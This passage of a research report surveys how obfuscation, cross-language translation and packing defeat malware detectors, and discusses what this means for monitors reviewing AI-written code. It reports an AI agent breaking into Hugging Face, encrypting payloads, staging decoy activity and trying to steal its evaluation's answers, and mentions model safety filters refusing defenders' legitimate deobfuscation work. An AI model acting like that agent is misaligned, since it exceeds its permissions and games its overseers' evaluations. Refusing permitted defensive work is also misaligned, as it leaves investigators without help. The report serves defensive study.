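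Huang and Lai (2025), in *Legacy Code, Live Risk*, ran a smaller test with one program written in four languages. Of 16 antivirus scanners, 10 flagged the version in one mainstream language and 15 flagged the version in another, while 5 flagged one of the two versions in older languages and none flagged the other. Huang and Lai attribute the gap to the payload's opening bytes, which were intact in the mainstream versions and broken up in the older ones. However, a smaller gap remained when the scanners executed the programs, even though all four versions behaved the same way, and byte layout doesn't explain it. The scanners' test environments may have covered some versions poorly, and with only one file per language, the result could also be specific to those four files.

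### Rare compilers in 399,043 real files

Apostolopoulos and colleagues also examined real-world malware, taking 399,043 Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of samples. They looked up each program's detection rate on VirusTotal, along with its language and compiler where listed. Detection rates varied more among the less common languages and compilers. A rare compiler had a larger effect than a rare language, so even malware in a common language had a low detection rate if its author used an unusual compiler.

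This agrees with the spread among the C compilers in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about cause. People who choose an unusual compiler may also write different malware or take more trouble to hide it. The collection is also biased because it includes only files that someone has recognised as malicious. If rare compilers help malware go unnoticed, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

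### Programs split between two languages

A program can also be only partly translated. WebAssembly is a compact, low-level language that browsers run alongside JavaScript, mostly to make demanding programs such as games faster. It has to import the browser's functions from JavaScript because it can't access them directly. A program's behaviour can therefore be split between the two languages, and a tool that reads only one of them will miss part of it.

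In *Wobfuscator* (2022), Romano, Lehmann and colleagues measured how translating part of a program into another language affects malware detectors. They built a tool that moves selected parts of a JavaScript program into WebAssembly. To check that it preserved behaviour, they applied it to six popular harmless libraries and ran the libraries' 2,017 tests, all of which passed. They then trained four detectors on ordinary scripts and measured recall on malicious scripts before and after partial translation. Ren and colleagues later tested the same four detectors with other obfuscation methods.

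| Detector | Recall on originals | Recall after partial translation |
|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 98% | 18% |
| ZOZZLE | 66% | 63% |
| JAST | 99% | 22% |
| JSTAP, using code structure | 99% | 0% |
| JSTAP, using names and values | 98% | 18% |

ZOZZLE's performance changed little, but it had missed a third of the malware to begin with. CUJO's fall is hard to interpret because its two percentages describe different sets of programs. Romano and colleagues left out scripts that a detector couldn't process, which reduced CUJO's sample from 5,649 scripts to 2,255. The performance of JAST and JSTAP fell just as much, although their samples hardly shrank.

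Romano and colleagues expected detectors that run the code to be largely unaffected, because a translated program still calls the same browser functions. They didn't test this. They also warned that adding translated malware to the training data could make a detector flag harmless translated code. They suggested analysing both languages together instead.

Xia, He and colleagues (2023), in *Static Semantics Reconstruction for Enhancing JavaScript-WebAssembly Multilingual Malware Detection*, tried this. They first used the same translation method on 21,191 malicious scripts and submitted them to VirusTotal. They counted a script as detected if at least two antivirus programs flagged it. The detection rate fell from 99.9% to 47.6%, and the average number of programs that flagged a script fell from 22.4 to 3.3.

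Their tool, JWBinder, traces how the two halves of a program connect, rewrites the WebAssembly half as something close to JavaScript, and puts it back where it would have been in the original program. Antivirus programs can then scan a single JavaScript file. In a random sample of 10,000 translated scripts, this step raised the detection rate from 49.1% to 86.2%. JWBinder caused false alarms on five of 1,000 harmless scripts translated the same way.

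The antivirus programs were the same before and after, with no new training examples or signatures, so at least in this case a shortage of samples can't have been the main obstacle. The recovery was only partial, though. On average, 8.3 programs flagged a restored script, compared with 22.4 for an original.

Running a detector built for WebAssembly did not work as well as analysing the languages together. MinerRay, which looks for hidden cryptocurrency mining, flagged none of the 10,000 WebAssembly files that Xia and colleagues extracted from the translated malware. The test was slightly unfair, since most of the malware presumably wasn't mining anything, but it shows that a tool that can read WebAssembly won't necessarily detect the WebAssembly part of a malicious program.

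Harnes and Morrison (2024), in *Cryptic Bytes*, studied ways to disguise WebAssembly programs without translation from JavaScript. They focused on cryptojacking, in which a website uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission. They produced over 22,000 disguised versions of ten mining programs and twelve harmless games and utilities.

Most of the detectors Harnes and Morrison tried, including VirusTotal's antivirus programs, performed so badly on the original files that obfuscation could hardly make them less accurate. The exception was MINOS, which converts a file into a small grey image and classifies the image, but the researchers had to retrain it first. A version trained on 193 files had recognised none of their miners. After they added their own undisguised programs to the training data, its F-score was 1.00 on those programs and averaged between 0.67 and 0.81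 on disguised versions, depending on the obfuscation tool.

The perfect score is inflated because MINOS had trained on the test files. The decline came largely from false alarms. Under one change to the order of execution, MINOS still flagged all ten miners but also flagged five of the twelve harmless programs. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern in two of their JavaScript detectors.

In early 2026, malware scanners could still miss suspicious content in WebAssembly. In *AndroWasm*, Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2026) placed such content in WebAssembly inside Android apps, and neither VirusTotal nor MobSF, a widely used app scanner, recognised it. They built the apps for the demonstration, so the result shows that the gap exists but doesn't measure how much real malware gets through it.

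### Competing explanations

There are three plausible reasons why detection falls, and each leads to a different forecast.

| Explanation | What should happen as defenders collect more samples |
|---|---|
| Defenders have too few samples in the language | Detection improves across the whole language, including for new malware families |
| Signatures match the output of one compiler | Detection improves for the builds that defenders have collected, then drops when authors switch compilers |
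| Static tools can no longer see the program's structure | Detection improves little until the tools can reconstruct that structure |

A shortage of samples is the most hopeful explanation, since time would solve the problem. The MINOS result seems to support it, because the detector failed with 193 training files and succeeded with more, but the added files were also the test files, so the detector may have memorised them. Defenders have more malware in C than in any other language and still missed much of what came from unusual compilers. This is evidence against a shortage of samples in the language as the cause, though defenders may have few samples from those compilers.

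The evidence for compiler-specific signatures is more direct. Changing only the C compiler changed the number of alarms several-fold, and files in which a search found the payload's bytes in one piece drew many more alarms than files in which it didn't. Xia and colleagues' work on JWBinder also supports this. Restoring only the data that the translation had moved into WebAssembly, such as text, raised detection from 49.1% to 81.0%, while restoring only the instructions raised it to 64.7%. The antivirus programs evidently relied more on recognisable data than on analysis of what the code does.

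Part of the gap still arises because translation removes structure that a particular tool can read. The antivirus program McAfee-GW-Edition flagged none of the translated scripts, but it flagged 47.5% of them once JWBinder had restored the instructions. Restoring the data barely improved its detection. The translated file must still contain everything the computer needs to carry out the behaviour, and JWBinder recovered much of the readable structure without running the program.

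The explanations can all be true, and their relative importance can vary by file. For complete programs in unusual languages, the main problem seems to be that signatures are tied to a compiler. When a program is split between JavaScript and WebAssembly, the larger problem is that each tool reads only one of the languages. More samples would not be enough in either case unless defenders used them to build detectors that depend less on the exact form of the code.

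### Has detection of Go and Rust malware improved?

Defenders have probably become better at detecting malware in newer languages as they gained experience with them, but there seems to be no published measurement of the trend. The best indirect evidence is the Hive ransomware's move from Go to Rust, which Synack's 2022 article *Hacking in tongues* describes as a response to defenders' growing familiarity with Go. If that account is right, experience with a language helps defenders, and attackers know it. The same article quotes the view that a new language may avoid antivirus signatures for a short time but that vendors adapt quickly.

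Defenders now have plenty of samples to study. Between February 2025 and August 2026, MalwareBazaar recorded 1,897 matches for a rule that identifies programs written in Rust. Analysis tools have improved as well. Cisco Talos reported in 2023 that standard disassembly software could usually recognise library functions, and that it was working on a method for Nim, where this was harder. VirusTotal has since begun using a language model to analyse Apple programs. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes several pieces of malware that the model found in one day's uploads and that every antivirus program had missed.

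More samples and better tools don't prove that detection has risen. In the MalwareBazaar data, the gap in detection rates between common and rare languages and compilers appeared both at first submission and in the latest scans. A higher rate in a later scan may only mean that vendors have added signatures for those particular files. To find out whether vendors have become better at recognising new Go and Rust malware, researchers would have to compare its detection rate on the day of first submission with that of C malware, year by year.

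## Packed and encrypted programs

A packed program stores most of its code as compressed or encrypted data, so a static detector can read only what the packer left exposed. Many classifiers trained on static features still scored well on packed malware, although researchers had long assumed that packing would defeat them. Some had learned to recognise packing itself, while others used traces of the original program that had survived it.

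### How packing works and who uses it

When someone runs a packed file, a short unpacking routine restores the original code in memory and then runs it. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) describes six levels of packer complexity. The simplest packers restore all the code in one step, while the most complex restore one fragment at a time, so the whole program is never in memory at once. Packers can also encode a program for a virtual machine, a simulated processor with its own instructions (*Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection*, 2021).

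How much a packer hides depends partly on its encryption. Here is a line from the averaging function used earlier, followed by the same line with every letter moved one place along the alphabet:

```
total = total + price
upubm = upubm + qsjdf
```

The second line hides the words but still shows that the first word occurs twice. Some packers use encryption nearly this weak, and a classifier can learn the patterns that remain. Strong encryption, such as the widely used AES standard, produces output that looks random to anyone without the key.

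That randomness is measurable. The entropy of a file is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value $i$, and values that never occur add nothing. A file that repeats a single byte has an entropy of 0. If all 256 values are equally common, the entropy is 8, and compressed or encrypted data usually comes close to that.

Ordinary packing is easy to notice. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) reports that classifiers can reliably separate packed from unpacked files using images of their bytes. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier that identified which of nine packers had produced a file, with precision and recall both at 99.99%. Detection is harder outside the laboratory, where many malware authors write their own packers. One popular signature-based tool misses about 30% of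 packed files.

Packing is weak evidence that a file is malicious. Software companies pack their products to protect trade secrets and prevent unlicensed use, and game makers do it to stop cheating. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study of 3 million downloads from 2014 in which 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the harmless ones used known packers. By Bayes' rule, finding a known packer in such a file multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 58/54, or about 1.07. In more recent data from a security company, about 75% of malware was packed, compared with up to 50% of harmless files. If the figure for harmless files is 50%, packing raises the odds by half.

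### Detecting packing instead of malice

To find out what classifiers learn from packed files, Aghakhani and colleagues needed to know whether each program was malicious and whether it was packed. They began with 50,724 Windows programs seen in use in 2017, which they called the wild dataset. It contained 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 4,396 unpacked harmless ones.

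They then ran these programs through nine existing packers and one they wrote themselves. This lab dataset added 341,444 files, for a total of 392,168. They compared the behaviour of the lab files with that of the originals, and 94.56% matched.

The researchers represented each file with 56,543 static features, including header fields, text strings, imported system functions and short sequences of bytes or instructions. They tried several kinds of classifier, found similar patterns in all of them, and reported results for random forests.

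In the first experiment, they trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs from the wild dataset. On new files of the same two kinds, it missed 3.82% of the malware and flagged 2.64% of the harmless programs, but it flagged 23.40% of packed harmless programs. When they repeated the experiment with packed files from the lab dataset, the classifier flagged 99.76% of packed harmless programs. The difference probably arises because harmless and malicious programs in the wild tend to use different packers, whereas those in the lab dataset use the same ones.

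Another experiment tested whether a classifier would learn to treat particular packers as signs that a program is malicious. The researchers split nine packers into a "good" group of four and a "bad" group of five. In the training data, all harmless programs were packed with good packers and all malicious programs with bad ones. The test data reversed this pairing. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how the packers were split. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the classifier had learned to judge programs by their packers, which led it to misclassify most of the test programs.

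In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) measured how UPX, a common packer, affects different kinds of malware detectors. They tested about 80,000 files, half of them malicious, before and after packing. Two of the detectors were classifiers they had trained on raw bytes, and the other four were commercial antivirus products, which the licences did not allow them to name.

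| Detector | Malware caught, original | Malware caught, packed | Harmless files flagged, original | Harmless files flagged, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using byte sequences | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| MalConv, a neural network | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |
| Antivirus 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Antivirus 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Antivirus 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
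| Antivirus 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

The trained classifiers mostly erred by flagging harmless files, as CUJO and CodeBERT did with disguised JavaScript. Fleshman and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' training data, in which most packed files were malicious. Three of the antivirus products instead missed more malware, possibly because packing hid the patterns in their signatures. The fourth probably unpacked UPX files before scanning them.

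Commercial products that use machine learning have had the same problem. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted harmless and malicious files packed by each of their ten packers to VirusTotal. Six products whose makers described them as using machine learning on static features alone flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files as malicious.

In all 60 pairings of a product with a packer, the product flagged harmless files at a rate within two percentage points of its rate for malicious files. Its verdicts therefore gave almost no information about whether a file was malicious. Vendors may have retrained their products since 2019.

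Such errors can spread to new detectors because researchers often use VirusTotal verdicts to label their training data. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, and more than ten antivirus programs flagged 564 of them. Anyone who counted alarms to label files would have labelled these Windows programs as malware, and a classifier trained on those labels would have learned the same mistake.

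Researchers had seldom checked whether packing was unevenly distributed in their data. Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on static malware classifiers. Ten did not mention packing or obfuscation, and another ten covered only unpacked programs. Seven more reported good results whether or not files were packed, but did not discuss how packing was distributed.

### Traces that survive packing

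Packing does not hide everything, because a classifier can still learn to tell packed malware from packed harmless programs. When Aghakhani and colleagues raised the share of packed programs among the harmless training files from zero to 100%, the false positive rate on packed lab files fell from 99.76% to 16.03%. When every training file was packed, the classifier missed 11.16% of the malware.

Performance improved further when the researchers trained and tested a separate classifier for each of the nine packers, using harmless and malicious files from that packer alone. The false positive rates ranged from 3.54% to 9.93%, and the classifiers missed between 2.70% and 8.85% of the malware. Since all the files in each test came from the same packer, the classifiers could not have told malicious files from harmless ones by recognising the packer.

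The classifiers used parts of the original file that packers often leave unchanged. Many Windows programs contain a Rich header, a record of the tools that built them. For one packer that always preserves this record, a classifier using only the Rich header was 89% accurate. The names of imported system functions were similarly useful for another packer, which keeps one function from each library the original program used.

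Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that packers preserve information that is useful for classification but doesn't necessarily capture a program's behaviour. One of the most useful features was the amount of initialized data declared in the file's header. Malicious programs declared more than harmless ones with five of the packers and less with three others. If this feature reflected malicious behaviour, the direction of the difference should not have depended on the packer.

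A classifier that relies on such traces may fail on a packer it has not seen. The researchers tested this in three ways:

| Training files | Test files | Harmless files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight lab packers | The ninth packer, in six of nine cases | 5.2% to 17.4% | 3.3% to 4.5% |
| Eight lab packers | The ninth packer, in the other three cases | 43.65%, 47.49% and 83.06% | 2.0% to 2.5% |
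| Wild dataset | Each lab packer | 43% to 100% | 0% to 1.7% |
| Lab dataset | Packed files from the wild dataset | 7% | 42% |

The three bad cases in the second row occurred because the classifier lacked evidence it usually relied on to recognize harmless programs. For two of the packers, the missing evidence was headers of CAB files, a Windows archive format, stored inside the programs. About 39% of the harmless programs in the wild dataset contained these headers, compared with 4% of the malicious ones, and most packers leave them readable. But few of the files that these two packers could process contained them. For the third packer, the missing evidence was version information that other packers usually keep.

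The last row matters most for security, since a defender can't collect every packer in advance. A model trained on nine packers missed about 42% of packed malware found in the wild. Malware authors often prefer custom packers, but the lab dataset had none except the researchers' own, which they left out of this experiment.

The failure in the third row was partly avoidable. When the researchers trained on the wild dataset using only the Rich header, the false positive rate fell from 43–99% to 8–32% for the five packers that always keep the header, but rose to almost 100% for the other four. The original classifier's inputs also included the header, but other features separated the training files better, so it relied more on those. A feature that would still work after a change of packer has no advantage in training unless the training data includes such a change.

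A classifier that relies on incidental traces can also be deliberately fooled. Aghakhani and colleagues trained one on a balanced mixture of programs, then altered all 2,494 malicious test files it had caught, without changing what the programs did. The classifier labeled 2,483 of the altered files harmless.

### When packing appears not to matter

The largest test on real samples found that packing did not seriously impair malware classification, though many researchers still expect it to. *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026), for example, describes static classifiers as highly sensitive to packing and prone to degrade on real malware that changes its form.

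Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, collected 67,000 malicious programs from VirusTotal in 2021 and 2022, 100 from each of 670 families. They added 16,611 harmless programs from a public software repository. Their random forest used almost the same kinds of static features as Aghakhani and colleagues used, and had a recall of 95.7%.

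They then compared how often the classifier recognised each family with the share of that family's files that used a known packer or similar protection. If packing hid malware, heavily packed families should have been harder to detect. The correlation was close to zero (0.015, $p = 0.51$), so they found no evidence of a linear relationship. Nine of the ten families that the classifier missed most often had less known packing than the dataset as a whole. Several were viruses that attach themselves to harmless programs, which makes their files resemble harmless ones.

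Dambra and colleagues attribute the result to the traces that common packers leave, citing Aghakhani and colleagues in support. The classifier also relied more on byte sequences for packed files, where they accounted for 62% of total feature importance, compared with 49% for unpacked files. The share of instruction sequences was 8% for packed files, down from 23% for unpacked ones. This is consistent with the classifier using the rest of the file when packing hides the code.

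The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different situations. Dambra and colleagues split each family between training and test data, so the classifier had usually been trained on files from the same family, and probably the same packers. Aghakhani and colleagues got their worst results when the packer was new. When Dambra and colleagues tested new families, though not specifically new packers, the accuracy of their static model fell to 81.5%, while a model that used recorded behaviour reached 89.8%.

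Their packing figures are also incomplete. They identified known packers or protectors in 22% of the malware and call this a lower bound, because their tools may not recognise custom packers. Some families they counted as mostly unpacked may therefore have been heavily packed, which would weaken any correlation. They acknowledge that undetected custom packers could explain why some families were hard to detect.

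More fundamentally, the correlation concerns only recall, so a classifier that treated packing as a sign of malice would pass this test too. Dambra and colleagues don't report a separate false positive rate for packed harmless programs. Their work is good evidence that common packers don't stop a classifier from catching familiar malware, but it doesn't establish that the classifier recognises what the malware does.

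### Which features classifiers rely on

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) used TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate a trained classifier and ranks the features the tree uses. Working with security experts, they located the top features in actual files and judged that 85% to 90% of these features did not reflect the program's behaviour.

Researchers trained a neural network on six mixtures of 8,792 files each, with five runs per mixture. Half of the files in every mixture were packed malware. The other half were harmless, and the share of these harmless files that were packed rose in steps from zero to 100% across the six mixtures.

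When all the harmless files were unpacked, the top feature in four of five runs was the text "QQSV". It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The letters are what appears when the bytes of four machine instructions, which a common compiler often produces in sequence, are read as text. The network was using this trace of an ordinary compiler as evidence that a file was harmless, and packing hides it.

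Balancing the data for packing removed one shortcut, but the network then relied on another. Once a fifth of the harmless files were packed, byte patterns from digital certificates, which software publishers use to sign their programs, replaced the compiler trace as the most influential features. In one run with a more even mixture, one such pattern occurred in 67% of the packed harmless files, 61% of the unpacked harmless files and 4% of the malware. Certificate patterns remained the most influential features even when every file was packed.

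A certificate is a reasonable clue to where a program came from, though Aghakhani and colleagues point out that malware such as Stuxnet carried valid signatures. Certificates would help little in monitoring an AI system's code, because the same model, compiler and company may produce both the harmful and the harmless files. A detector that relies on differences in origin could lose most of its accuracy on such code.

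Mohammed and Zhang found similar features when they replaced the neural network with a different kind of classifier. When they used EMBER, another collection of Windows programs, a different feature dominated each of three runs: a measure of local randomness, the import of a single graphics function, and the presence of web addresses.

The 85% to 90% figure needs some caution because it describes the features in a small imitation tree, which may leave out weaker signals that the real classifier combines. The experts also had to decide what counted as behaviour, and they included short instruction sequences, which are at best indirect evidence of it. The study is not independent of the earlier experiments, since its main data are the wild dataset of Aghakhani and colleagues, who drew many of those files from EMBER. It examines an established problem more closely in much the same data, and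 other collections might produce different proportions.

### What no static reader can recover

Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program with AES and leaves none of the usual traces outside the encrypted data. They trained a classifier on 11,929 harmless and 11,929 malicious files from this packer, and it was still 72.67% accurate on 5,113 new files of each kind. The harmless programs in their collection tended to be larger, and encryption preserved this difference in size, which also affected the entropy of the packed files.

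File size and entropy have nothing to do with malice. When the researchers removed them and reselected the remaining features from a balanced set of these files, accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

A short argument shows why better training could not have helped. Let $X$ be everything that a detector receives about a file, and suppose that $X$ has the same distribution for malicious and harmless files. Then for any scoring method $s$ and any threshold $t$,

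$$P(s(X) > t \mid \text{malicious}) = P(s(X) > t \mid \text{harmless}).$$

The left side is recall and the right side is the false positive rate. They are equal at every threshold, so the AUC is 0.5. The argument makes no assumption about how $s$ works, so it applies to a random forest, to a language model asked for a verdict, and to a probe on a reviewing model, whose activations are computed from $X$. A larger model can use the information in a file better, but it can't recover information about that file that isn't in its input. A probe on the writing model may do better if that model processed the code before it was encrypted.

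The packer in this experiment stores the decryption key in the file so that the program can run by itself. The information missing from the classifier's features was therefore still in the file, and a tool that used the key could recover the original program. Running the file also recovers it. The strict limit applies when the key is stored elsewhere, because then even a perfect reader of the file would have to guess.

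*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved that, even when the code is fully visible, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects others. Suppose such a procedure, $D$, existed. Someone could write a program $P$ that runs $D$ on itself and infects other programs only if $D$ classifies it as harmless. $P$ would then infect nothing if $D$ classified it as a virus and spread if $D$ classified it as harmless, so $D$ would be wrong in both cases. A later version of this work, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), concluded that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

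*Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) describes a proof by Chess and White that some viruses have no error-free detector, even if an analyst understands them completely. Another proof showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will unpack itself.

Bueno and colleagues object that these proofs assume computers with unlimited time and memory. They show that detecting unpacking is decidable for programs with limited memory. When running time is limited, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A detector for real computers is therefore possible in theory but may take impractically long on some programs.

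In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed that programs can be deliberately made hard to analyse without running them. They built a tool that rewrites a program so that its next step, or the location of its data, depends on a value that is hard to work out without running the code. They proved that, for one version, finding this value exactly is NP-hard. The rewritten programs evaded advanced detectors that analysed what instructions do instead of matching their text. Unlike a packer, the tool leaves the instructions in the file but makes them hard to interpret.

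None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate on the files that a monitor receives. Cohen's proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it is consistent with one that catches 99% of real malware. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice. The hardness proof by Moser and colleagues concerns only the exact value that the code computes. A classifier might still detect that the code looks unusual, though it would then need to avoid flagging harmless programs that use the same protection.

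Moser and colleagues conclude that static detection needs dynamic analysis as a complement, because a program has to carry out its real instructions when it runs. A monitor that only reads code should therefore have a separate "unreadable" verdict, so that it can send encrypted files for a test run. If it has to call every encrypted file either malicious or harmless, it will flag legitimate developers' files or miss hidden malware.

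## Output checks that deobfuscate or run the code

The classifiers described so far mostly analyzed disguised code as it was. A defender can also restore a readable version of the program first, or run it and record what it does. A probe has to be compared with these methods too, since outperforming a classifier that labels packed code as malicious just because it is packed would be little evidence of the probe's value.

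### Restoring readable JavaScript

Deobfuscation turns disguised code back into readable code with the same behaviour. Google's system CASCADE divides the work between a language model and a compiler tool. It handles only text strings hidden by Obfuscator.IO, which *CASCADE* describes as the JavaScript obfuscator that malware developers use most.

Here is a harmless line of JavaScript, followed by a simplified version of what such a tool makes of it:

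```javascript
console.log("cat");
console[get(12)](get(7));
```

The function `get` looks up entries in a table elsewhere in the file, where entry 12 is "log" and entry 7 is "cat". JavaScript can call a function by a name stored as a string, so hiding the strings also hides which browser functions a script calls. In real obfuscated files, the table starts in the wrong order, and each call goes through extra functions before it reaches the table.

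CASCADE restores the strings in five steps:

1. A signature rule picks out scripts that Obfuscator.IO has processed. Most of the millions of scripts that Google checks each day go no further.
2. The system numbers the statements in the script. Google's model Gemini returns the numbers of the three that contain the table, the lookup function and the code that reorders the table.
3. The system checks that these parts depend on one another in the expected way and on nothing else in the script. If they don't, it discards Gemini's answer.
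4. An isolated JavaScript engine runs the three parts, which puts the table in the right order.
5. The compiler tool goes through the rest of the script, works out which entry each call requests, and replaces the call with the text that the engine returns.

Gemini only locates the three parts and never writes the restored code. Google's researchers chose this split because restoring one file takes hundreds of exact calculations, and a single error can reverse a condition. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to deobfuscate a program that prints "world hello", it answered "hello world", although its reasoning contained the right phrase. Older tools used fixed rules that recognised the three parts by exact patterns, so trivial changes in syntax broke them.

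The researchers obfuscated about 3,000 ordinary scripts at four levels of strength. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, found the right parts in 98.8% of the resulting files. It returned an answer for 99.3% of them, and 99.56% of those answers were correct. At the highest level of obfuscation, it found the right parts in 96% of files, mainly because some files were too long for the model. The compiler stage finished within 60 seconds without crashing on 98.9% of files, taking 2.3 seconds and recovering 945 strings on average. This figure doesn't measure whether the recovered strings matched the originals.

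Google uses CASCADE to find malicious JavaScript on its platforms, but these results measure how well it restores code. There are no figures for its recall or false alarms in detecting malicious code. The CASCADE paper also leaves other obfuscation techniques and obfuscators for later work.

A restored script is ordinary text, so a reviewing model can process it and a probe can score it. Deobfuscation can therefore help a probe as well as serve as an alternative to one. A fair comparison between a probe and a language model asked for a verdict would give both the same restored code.

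### When a language model writes the restored program

In *JSDEOBSBENCH*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) tested how well models deobfuscate JavaScript without the help of a compiler tool. They obfuscated 1,298 programs, each of which solved a different coding problem, in seven ways, singly and in combination, to produce 36,260 test programs. Every problem came with inputs and expected outputs, so the researchers could run a deobfuscated program and check that it still worked.

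They also measured how much shorter the code became. Let $E$ be program length, counted in operators and operands, $P'$ the obfuscated program and $P''$ the restored one. The simplification score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{E(P'')}{E(P')}.$$

Halving the program's length scores 0.5, and returning the program unchanged scores 0. Replacing a meaningless name with a good one earns no credit.

A separate test used 4,515 malicious scripts. These had no expected outputs, so the researchers compared the scripts' recorded behaviour before and after deobfuscation. The table includes two conventional rule-based tools, JS-deobfuscator and Synchrony. The figures are averages over the types of obfuscation.

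| Model or tool | Ordinary programs that still worked | Simplification | Malicious scripts with the same behaviour | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0.38 | 8% | 0.52 |
| Codestral | 84% | 0.36 | 22% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 64% | 0.27 | 25% | 0.29 |
| CodeLlama | 60% | 0.34 | 22% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1 | 44% | 0.20 | 9% | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.64 |
| JS-deobfuscator | 84% | 0.02 | 84% | 0.08 |
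| Synchrony | 84% | 0.22 | 86% | 0.17 |

Correctness and simplification need to be judged together. A tool that returned every program unchanged would always preserve its behaviour, and JS-deobfuscator comes close to doing that. Mistral 7B simplified the malicious scripts more than any other model but preserved the behaviour of only 3% of them. In a security check, a simpler but incorrect version could be worse than the obfuscated original, because the model may have removed the malicious part.

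Chen and colleagues examined failed cases by hand. Some models repeated the instructions or their own output until they ran out of space, and some scripts were too long to restore in full. Other outputs were valid programs that behaved differently from the original. In one case, the original joined three pieces of input in the order third, first, second, but the restored version used the order second, first, third. A reader checking the restored code would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

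GPT-4o did poorly on malware largely because it refused many requests that triggered its safety filtering, so only a third of its answers were valid programs. The malicious scripts were also harder for all the models because some were already obfuscated before the researchers obfuscated them further.

Even on harmless programs, combining all seven obfuscation techniques cut GPT-4o's success rate from 93% to about 11% and the conventional tools' rates almost to zero.

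All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model can restore in late 2026. Refusals, however, were still hindering defenders in July 2026.

### The payloads recovered at Hugging Face

That month, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators had to reconstruct the agent's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on the company's own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs in-house.

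With GLM-5.2, they reconstructed a timeline, listed the credentials that the agent had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of days.

The company published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. By then the investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. They had also used open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, to decipher most of the payloads the agent had encrypted.

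They matched the recovered actions to commands and to the company's logs, and concluded that the agent had been trying to steal the solutions to its own evaluation. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with that evaluation.

No reader can undo strong encryption without the key (see the section on packing), so the investigators must have had the keys or enough information to derive them, unless the encryption was weak. They had also retrieved some of the agent's own logs, which gave them far more context than a monitor gets from a single file. "Most" is not a measured success rate, since nobody had a complete set of the original payloads to compare with the results. The case is still good evidence that an open-weight model from 2026 can help to restore real attack code. It doesn't show whether such a model could do so fast enough to block an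 attack, because this work took place after the intrusion.

### An agent that reverse-engineers files

After code is restored, a check still has to decide whether it is malicious. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* presented a prototype agent that carries out the whole process of reverse engineering on a suspect file, working out what the compiled program does without its source code.

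Project Ire first uses conventional tools to identify the file's type and structure, then maps the possible routes through the program. A language model agent works through the important functions, calling other tools as needed. These include decompilers, which turn machine instructions back into something like source code, and sandboxes, which run suspect programs in isolation. The agent logs each finding as evidence and writes a report with a verdict of malicious or harmless. It can also call a validator, which checks the report's claims against the evidence and statements from human experts.

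In one example, the agent described some code as a defence against debugging tools, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported. The agent still correctly classified the file as malicious because other functions shut down antivirus programs.

Microsoft reports two tests:

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Recall | 83% | 26% |
| Harmless files flagged | 2% | 4% |

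The drivers came from public collections of known malicious and harmless files. No other automated tool at Microsoft could classify the nearly 4,000 hard files, so the company had set them aside for human experts. These files were also newer than the language models' training data, so the models can't have memorised reports about them. A recall of 26% is low, but the malware detected would otherwise have waited for a human.

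The precision figures can mislead because precision depends on how common malware is in the test. If $p$ is the malicious share, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

With a precision of 0.89, $r$ = 0.26 and $f$ = 0.04, $p$ is about 0.55, so more than half of the hard files were probably malicious. At the first section's hypothetical company, with only 100 bad changes in a million, the same rates would produce 26 correct alarms and about 40,000 false ones, or roughly 1,500 alarms for each bad change found. The true ratio would probably be lower, since most code changes are easier to judge than files that defeated every other tool.

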